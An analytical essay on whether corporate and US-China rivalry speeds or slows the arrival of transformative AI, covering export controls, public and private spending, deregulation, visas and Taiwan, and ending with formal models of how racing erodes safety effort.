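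Rewards for second place can slow a race considerably. Suppose the winner in the two-rival example gets 75 of the 100 and the loser gets 25. Winning is then worth only 50 more than losing, and the average wait rises from 6.5 years to 10, the same as for the partners. Being in the race is now worth 25, which is also what the loser receives, so a firm gives up nothing when its rival wins, and neither firm gains at the other's expense by speeding up. If both got 50 regardless of who was first, the average wait would be 18.2 years, longer than with a single developer, because each would hold back in the hope that the other would pay for the research. Gilbert finds the same pattern across the theory, with competition generally strengthening the incentive to innovate if the winner can exclude imitators and weakening it otherwise.

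Findings that spread between labs weaken the incentive in a similar way. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability research immediately, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Real labs are far from this case because they publish late and keep much of their work private. The simple models also leave out an opposite effect. A lab that copies a rival's method saves months of work and can stay in a race it would otherwise have abandoned. Overall, the spread of findings could either speed up or slow down development.

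Labs compete both for today's customers and to develop the next model, and these two kinds of competition may have opposite effects on innovation. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) argue in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in the existing product market reduces it. They add that research in a market may move too fast and involve too little risk. In AI, several labs could rush to develop the same approach while nobody tries a less certain one.

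The theory probably fits AI worst on the supply of chips. Rivals in the worked example can buy any amount of research without making it more expensive for each other, but frontier labs all draw on a limited supply of advanced chips. If every lab tries to double its research in the same year, much of the extra money will only raise chip prices. Competition can still change how labs use the chips they have. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

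Dividing a limited supply of chips among competitors can also waste some of it. When four labs train similar models, they duplicate much of the work. A single developer with all the chips could use them for larger training runs or for four different experiments, though it might not use them as urgently. Over several years the supply grows, because high chip prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Rivalry may therefore increase the total amount of AI research more over a decade than over a single year.

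## How governments speed development up

Governments can change the prize, the number of competitors and the cost of research, all of which economists' models of invention races take as given. A government can pay for research, buy the resulting products, clear land and power for data centers, steer investment toward AI, or decline to regulate it. It would do some of this even without a foreign rival, to raise growth or win votes, so only what it does because of the rival counts as an effect of national competition.

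### The bomb and the Moon

People who want a national AI effort often point to two American programs that the government funded almost entirely. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The first federal grant for the research was $6,000. Spending rose sharply after the Army took over in 1942, and by the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

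Fear of Germany sped up the American atomic bomb project mainly by leading the Army to try several ways of making bomb fuel at once. Nobody knew which would work, so the Army built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. The first test came in July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, had less money and less urgency, and took almost six years from its 1947 decision to build its own bomb to its first test.

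The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and in November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress German scientists had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States used the bomb on Japan, which was nowhere near building one. Stalin then ordered an all-out Soviet effort. With help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly.

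In 1959, NASA expected to land people on the Moon after 1970. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing before the end of the decade. NASA's share of federal spending rose from under 1 percent in 1961 to over 4 percent in 1966. Apollo cost about $25 billion, or roughly $260 billion today. Kennedy privately told NASA's head in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that the expense made sense only as a way to beat the Russians.

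The Soviet Union did not commit to a Moon landing until 1964, and its Moon rocket failed on all four flights. Americans landed in July 1969. By then NASA's budget had been falling for three years. The agency cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the last crew came home in December 1972. Rivalry brought the landing forward by at least a year or two, and perhaps by decades, but it did not sustain the program once the United States had won.

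AI differs from both cases in ways that affect speed. The Moon landing gave the space race a finish line, and AI has none, as Arbel and Tokson point out. The Moon program also had no customers, so the money went elsewhere once the rivalry stopped mattering. If China abandoned AI tomorrow, American labs would still have customers, investors and competition from each other. The bomb project may be the better warning, because its builders kept working at full speed after the reason for hurrying had disappeared.

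### Public money and private money

The closest American counterpart today is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that President Trump created in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project. Its funding is much smaller. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing power and access to models. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. Both chambers refused, and a Senate draft from November 2026 would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said funding limited its impact.

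Most of this money pays for using AI in science, which does little to make AI itself more capable. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of them shared $159 million in October. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes work on fusion, rare-earth extraction, enzymes and particle accelerators. One project aims to cut the time it takes to design chips for extreme cold and radiation from months to minutes. Such methods might later help with AI chips, but none of the twelve projects aims to build a frontier model.

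The military is also a customer. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defense contractors warned of Chinese spending. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are useful to a young company but small compared with the capital spending of Amazon alone, which averaged more than $800 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

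After the companies' first-quarter results, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned up to $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. By November the total was on track to reach $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. Most of the money buys chips and data centers. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, 83 percent more than a year earlier.

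| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | First year of the program | More than $5 billion |
| Genesis Mission, company commitments | First year of the program | $2.5 billion |
| Chinese state-backed data centers (reported, unconfirmed) | Five years | $295 billion, or about $59 billion a year |
| All new investment in Chinese computing networks (official forecast) | 2026–2030 | $589 billion, or about $118 billion a year |
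| Capital spending by four American companies | 2026 | About $740 billion |

In the United States, businesses pay for almost all of the rapid AI development. The federal commitments to Genesis equal less than 1 percent of what the four companies will spend in a single year. That one-year spending is nearly three times the full cost of Apollo and more than 2 percent of American GDP, whereas NASA's budget peaked at about 0.7 percent of GDP.

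Rivalry between companies explains this spending better than rivalry between states does. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later they were $45.2 billion short. Investors cut nearly $900 billion from the value of the biggest technology companies after seeing the results. In April, Mark Zuckerberg had told analysts that Meta lacked "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow, but he raised the budget. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, thought the companies kept investing because the payoff from leading in AI seemed so high.

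Some of this money doesn't speed up development, because chips are scarce. Meta raised its budget partly because components had become more expensive, and public spending in the same market would raise prices further.

### China's plans

In China the state's share is larger and harder to measure. The country's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, expects 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Its spokesperson said the money would come mainly from enterprises. Seven weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the commission and other agencies were drafting a 2 trillion yuan plan that would rely mainly on government bonds and state investment funds. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*,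 notes that the government had not confirmed the plan and that the plan left out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

Even the larger figure comes to about a sixth of the four American companies' annual spending. Competition with the United States is also only part of the reason for it. Computing is one of six "networks", along with others such as water supply and underground pipes, that Beijing wants to build to raise domestic demand and steady the economy. At least 80 percent of the technology must reportedly come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. This rule is a clearer sign of rivalry, since it would protect the data centers from American export controls.

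Transformer argued in 2026 that a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require centralized compute, and that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralize it. Soon afterwards, Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to link scattered data centers into one network by 2028, with state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom running most of them. The plan is a step toward central control, but its stated purpose is to give companies in healthcare, transport and city management more computing power. If the government changed its mind, it could still use the network to train a frontier model.

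Beijing also steers investment directly. Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026) lists a fund of up to 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for technology startups, announced in 2025, and a 344 billion yuan semiconductor fund from 2024. In May 2026, a state AI fund was seeking to lead an investment round in DeepSeek that might bring the company 3 to 4 billion yuan, roughly half a billion dollars. That would be a large sum for a Chinese lab, though small by the standards of American labs. State money probably matters more in China because private investors there put in far less. Abiri's law article, discussed below, cites Stanford figures of $9 billion in private AI investment in China in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States.

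The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion, mostly to bring chip manufacturing to the United States, and supporters presented it as a way to compete with China. In August 2025, the U.S. government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Chip factories take years to build, so these measures can do little to speed up AI research this year, but they may ease the chip shortage later in the decade.

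### Land and power

Even a company with $100 billion needs permission to build a data center and a way to power it, and governments can speed up both. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer federal land for them. The AI Action Plan, released the same month, justified faster construction by citing the race with China.

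AI companies had asked for this in the same terms. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough energy, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. In 2024 it installed about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of total American capacity, though most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time.

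Federal orders cannot remove local opposition. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and six more governorships, and many candidates had promised to act on data centers. The industry has invoked China in response to this opposition too. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centers.

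### The argument that China would win

Regulation is the most disputed channel. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

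In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. A trade group's leader called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements made the same argument. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Nearly all Republican senators voted to remove it, although their party had used the China argument most. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, did much to defeat the ban.

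In December 2025, Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, this time without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration found too burdensome. The following March, the White House asked Congress to override such laws (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that 50 sets of rules threatened "America's lead in the AI race". Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

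In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI but could still regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two later introduced the FRONTIER Act. After the midterms, Trahan proposed changing the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

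This history mixes two arguments. The first is that companies lose time when 50 states have different rules. That may well be true, but it supports a single national law, which could be strict. The June draft shows that a ban on state rules can be combined with federal audits. The second argument is that rules China does not have would put America at too great a disadvantage. Vice President JD Vance has made the strongest version of this argument, warning that America might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if it paused for safety. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries, but three years later he called for a slowdown himself.

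In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this second argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He says the argument holds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

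Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. Such percentages exaggerate how far a follower has caught up, but a lag of three to nine months in late 2026 still supports his argument. He also argues that deregulation exposes every country to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls, whichever country is ahead.

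Abiri's case that rules need not slow anyone down is weaker. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration fees from drug companies and fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. When the British financial regulator let startups test products under supervision, authorization took 40 percent less time. These examples show only that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, while his opponents dispute that a regulated company is faster than an unregulated one. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the American banking law of 2010.

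Chinese AI labs do face regulation. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. But Beijing has also loosened its approach in response to competition. It dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. The remaining rules mostly control content and do not cap model capabilities.

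If Abiri is right that good safety rules take little time to follow, then removing them speeds development up only slightly, and national rivalry makes AI less regulated without making it arrive much sooner. The American rules that politicians have removed so far took developers little time to follow. President Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required basic safety reports, and dropping them doesn't make training much faster. Many of the state laws under attack cover the use of AI, such as a Texas law that makes health care providers disclose it to patients. Repealing them would do more to help companies sell AI than to help them develop it.

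The China argument may have a larger effect on rules that do not exist yet. A limit on training runs, or a requirement to get a license before starting one, could delay a lab by months. Neither the June draft nor Trahan's revision contains such a limit, although her version would make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement.

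## How rivalry between states slows development down

Governments in a race also try to slow each other down. They can cut off a rival's chip supply, keep research secret and turn away foreign scientists, and their disputes can interrupt supplies that every developer needs. The date when transformative AI first arrives depends on the leading labs, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. A measure that slows only Chinese labs delays transformative AI in China without changing when it first arrives elsewhere.

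### The rules in late 2026

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to a rival country. The United States imposed them on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The Commerce Department then extended them to more chip-making machines and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

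Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has considered sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips, case by case. Before that, it expected to refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia may ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to American customers, the sales must not reduce American supply, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. By May the department had licensed about 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, a quarter of the number requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026).

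Few of the H200 chips that the US cleared for sale to China reached Chinese data centers. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use domestic processors. In November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Much of China's chip shortage in 2026 therefore resulted from Beijing's choice to limit imports.

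Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that after October 2023 they could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them, so data centers multiplied in Malaysia and neighboring countries. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a license to supply advanced American chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says most advanced chips bound for Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and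 four Southeast Asian countries now need licenses too.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of Chinese compute differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that China got about 10 percent of the compute supplied since 2022, including chips made in China, and the United States got 72 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total.

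The American share of new compute is growing. It was 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing and assumes that only about a quarter of such cases come to light. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Nobody knows the true detection rate, so the 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia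 in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### What the shortage costs Chinese labs

Chinese developers have described the limits of their hardware. In leaked remarks to investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated with 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running a finished model, but estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's current chips for training. Meituan, a delivery company that trained a large model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, said the chips' small memory was its main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

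In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan blamed Chinese labs' difficulties on a lack of capital as well as on export controls. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Relaxing export controls would do little for a lab that can't afford more chips.

A rough calculation shows how long the controls might delay China. Heffernan relays an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage is equivalent to 13 months, or about three and a quarter months per doubling if every doubling is worth the same. Astral Codex Ten reports the institute's projections of how much compute the United States would add in 2026 for each unit China added, under different policies. Combining the two gives the leads below.

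| Policy | American compute added per unit of Chinese compute | Implied lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, no smuggling | 31 | 16 months |
| Controls, smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 11 months |
| Large legal exports of advanced chips | About 2 | 3 months |

On these figures, controls with the usual smuggling lengthen the American lead by seven or eight months compared with large legal exports. If distillation erases half of any lead, as the institute estimated, the gain is about four months. The calculation treats compute added in one year as a lab's whole training budget, so the results show only the rough size of the effect. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker competitors, claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both smuggling and distillation. The 16-month lead in the first row is within that range.

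### Chinese chips and Chinese methods

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips and to use them better. Spending is shifting to Chinese chipmakers. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs finding that Chinese companies traditionally spent 50 to 75 percent of their capital budgets on foreign chips, and predicts that more of this money will go to Chinese producers. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

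Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Huawei's chips are so much weaker that their total computing power will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. The company has relied on a stockpile of Korean memory that will probably run out in 2026, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. China's memory makers are expanding, so after 2028 the weakness of each chip will matter more. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and they fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's suppliers do.

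Beijing has kept out the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. It gave up that compute in the hope of becoming independent of foreign chips later. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would pursue independence whether or not Washington sold it chips, and the refusal supports this. But Beijing might have been less determined if Washington had never cut off its supply.

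The evidence on efficiency is also mixed. Cunningham describes how Meituan designed its model for weak hardware. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, and it stores common patterns in memory to reduce the chips' calculations. He estimates that the final training run took about 33 days, and concludes that export controls increasingly affect how Chinese labs design models rather than whether they can build them. Astral Codex Ten argues that American and Chinese researchers were already trying as hard as they could to save compute, and that Chinese models need as much compute as American models of the same quality. Both can be right, because a design that makes the best use of weak chips may not save compute on good ones. Meituan's model also performs below the leading systems.

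### What the controls do to the frontier

Export controls may speed up the leading labs. Advanced chips are scarce, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese customer usually goes to someone else. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that unfilled orders for its newest chips were large enough to prevent any loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

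As an illustration, suppose that total supply is fixed and that without controls China would buy another 20 percent of new compute, all at the expense of American buyers. The American share would fall from 78 to 58 percent. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. American buyers would then reach any given level of purchases later by

ln(78/58) / ln(2.5) = 0.32 years,

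or about four months. The delay to AI itself would be shorter, since better algorithms also drive progress and higher demand would eventually bring more factories. Still, this puts the effect of controls on the frontier at somewhere between nothing and a few months' acceleration.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay opposing export controls, argues that they have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, which will reduce research budgets and slow innovation over the next decade. The argument looks doubtful for Nvidia while other customers are waiting to buy its chips. It is more plausible for the companies that make chip-making machines, because new factories in other countries may not make up for the Chinese ones they can no longer supply.

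Export controls could also slow frontier AI development if they leave a rival too far behind to catch up. In the step-by-step races that Fudenberg and colleagues modeled, the leader then puts in less effort. American labs are unlikely to ease off for this reason, since they are still racing each other.

### Secrecy and open models

Secrecy makes each side repeat the other's work. If an American lab spends a month of compute on a failed idea and tells nobody, a Chinese lab may spend another month learning the same thing. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and national rivalry gives them another. The Cairo Review essay describes a move toward closed development, in which the leading American labs work closely with their government and keep their most advanced systems even from allies.

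How much secrecy slows frontier developers depends on how much they could learn from everyone else. Heffernan notes that China leads in the number of AI papers, in citations and in patents, so losing sight of Chinese research could slow them considerably. Secrecy can also speed up development, because a discovery that stays private gives its owner a longer advantage, and in the race models this makes developers work harder to find one.

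Much Chinese AI work is still public. Chinese labs release model weights partly to win users from more expensive American models, and Meituan published details of how it divided the work among its chips. The November rule also removed a Biden administration control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so knowledge evidently crosses borders quickly despite the rivalry.

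An open model that trails the frontier by several months does not advance it directly, but the leading developers can copy a useful technique from the model and apply it with ten times as much compute. The model may also take customers from those developers, leaving them less money to invest. It is hard to say which effect matters more.

### Researchers who stay away

When a country refuses visas to foreign scientists, its labs have fewer people to choose from. The best researchers are scarce, and Mark Zuckerberg offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. crypto.news' *Stanford 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the number of AI researchers entering the United States fell by 89 percent in seven years, and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

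These two figures imply that the number fell by about 45 percent over the first six years and then dropped sharply. Stanford attributes the decline partly to the Trump administration's restrictions on H-1B visas, which cover skilled workers from every country and are not aimed at China, so only part of the decline is an effect of national rivalry. The decline is also in new arrivals, and most researchers already at American labs have stayed, so the damage would build up over years.

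Unlike chip controls, visa limits directly slow the leading American labs, because many of the researchers kept out would have worked there. Some will work for Chinese labs instead, which narrows the gap between the two countries. Limits on joint research also slow development, since they keep American and Chinese scientists from combining what they know. But AI now does a growing share of research work, so a shortage of researchers may matter less in future than a shortage of chips.

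### A break in supply

A conflict over Taiwan could slow AI development everywhere. Taiwanese factories make the most advanced AI chips for American companies. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing believed those chips were about to give the United States AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. That exposure gives Beijing a reason for caution, but it would not protect American labs from a disruption in supply.

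If a war stopped the production of AI chips for a year in which the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, the stock would end the year at 40 percent of the level it would have reached. AI would still progress, because existing data centers would keep running and researchers would keep improving algorithms. But factories damaged in the war could take several years to replace.

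China can also restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It did so in 2025, after the United States tightened its controls, and some electric car makers had to stop production. SemiAnalysis recounts that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume some sales to China to restart the shipments. The retaliation loosened the chip controls, which sped up AI development in China, the country that was behind. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry again promised countermeasures but did not name any.

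### Weighing the brakes against the accelerators

Rivalry between states has so far slowed China much more than it has slowed the frontier. The chip controls probably delayed Chinese labs by months and may have helped the leading labs. Visa limits and secrecy slow the leading labs, but new compute has kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The forces speeding up the frontier are also mostly commercial, since American companies spend far more on AI than their government does. Unless there is a war, state rivalry therefore probably has a small net effect on when transformative AI first arrives, and it is uncertain whether that effect is to hasten or delay it.

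A war could change that. Suppose that controls bring transformative AI forward by four months, the most that the example above allows, and that a conflict over Taiwan would delay it by two years. If rivalry raised the chance of such a conflict by 17 percentage points, the expected delay would cancel the gain. If controls saved less than four months, a smaller increase in that chance would be enough.

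The Institute for Progress and Anthropic estimate the gap between the two countries, not when transformative AI will first arrive. To estimate how rivalry affects that date, researchers would need to know who bought the chips that China could not, how much the leading labs have learned from Chinese work, where the scientists who did not get American visas went, and how much compute Chinese labs rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that cloud providers do not publish the last of these figures, if they track it at all.

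The November rule may provide a test. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies must have licenses by mid-February 2027, so any effect should begin to show in the models that Chinese labs release later that year. If those labs fall further behind while American progress continues at the same rate, that would suggest the rule slowed only the country that was behind. The test will be imperfect because Huawei's output and American efforts to prevent distillation will also be changing.

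## How racing changes the effort spent on safety

Rivalry could affect how safe transformative AI is, even if it barely affects when that AI arrives. Testing a model delays its sale by weeks, and safety research uses chips and engineers that could otherwise make the next model more capable. A lab that fears losing may do less of both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest between the United States and China to reach AGI first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices". Their argument is about incentives, and most of the evidence for it comes from theoretical models.

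### Why a narrow lead makes the leader less safe

Much of the later theory builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that strikes every team.

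A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *L* to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

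*s* − *L* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is *L*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. It would like to be safer, but then the follower would gain by being reckless and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

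To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly over a range, here from 0 to 1. Small leads are then more common than large ones, and a lead of *L* has probability density 2(1 − *L*). At an enmity of 1, the average risk of disaster is

∫ (1 − *L*) · 2(1 − *L*) d*L* = 2/3, with *L* running from 0 to 1.

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader is completely safe once its lead reaches 0.5, so only smaller leads add to the risk:

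∫ (1 − 2*L*) · 2(1 − *L*) d*L* = 5/12, with *L* running from 0 to 0.5.

These numbers depend on the assumptions that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, and that full safety slows a team by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst possible teams, so they are not forecasts for AI. The more useful finding is the pattern that risk is highest when the rivals are close and each would hate to lose. In this model, any safety the winner gives up adds to its speed, so the same decision makes AI arrive earlier and makes it more dangerous.

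Anything that makes losing the race less painful lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit, would do this.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which teams know less about each other. The table shows the results of their formulas when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

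| Average risk of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that knows nothing cannot tell when the race is close. If such a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. The extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 1/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. Extra teams make matters worse because a little more speed is worth as much as before, but each team is less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster.

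In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having more developers also favors speed. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

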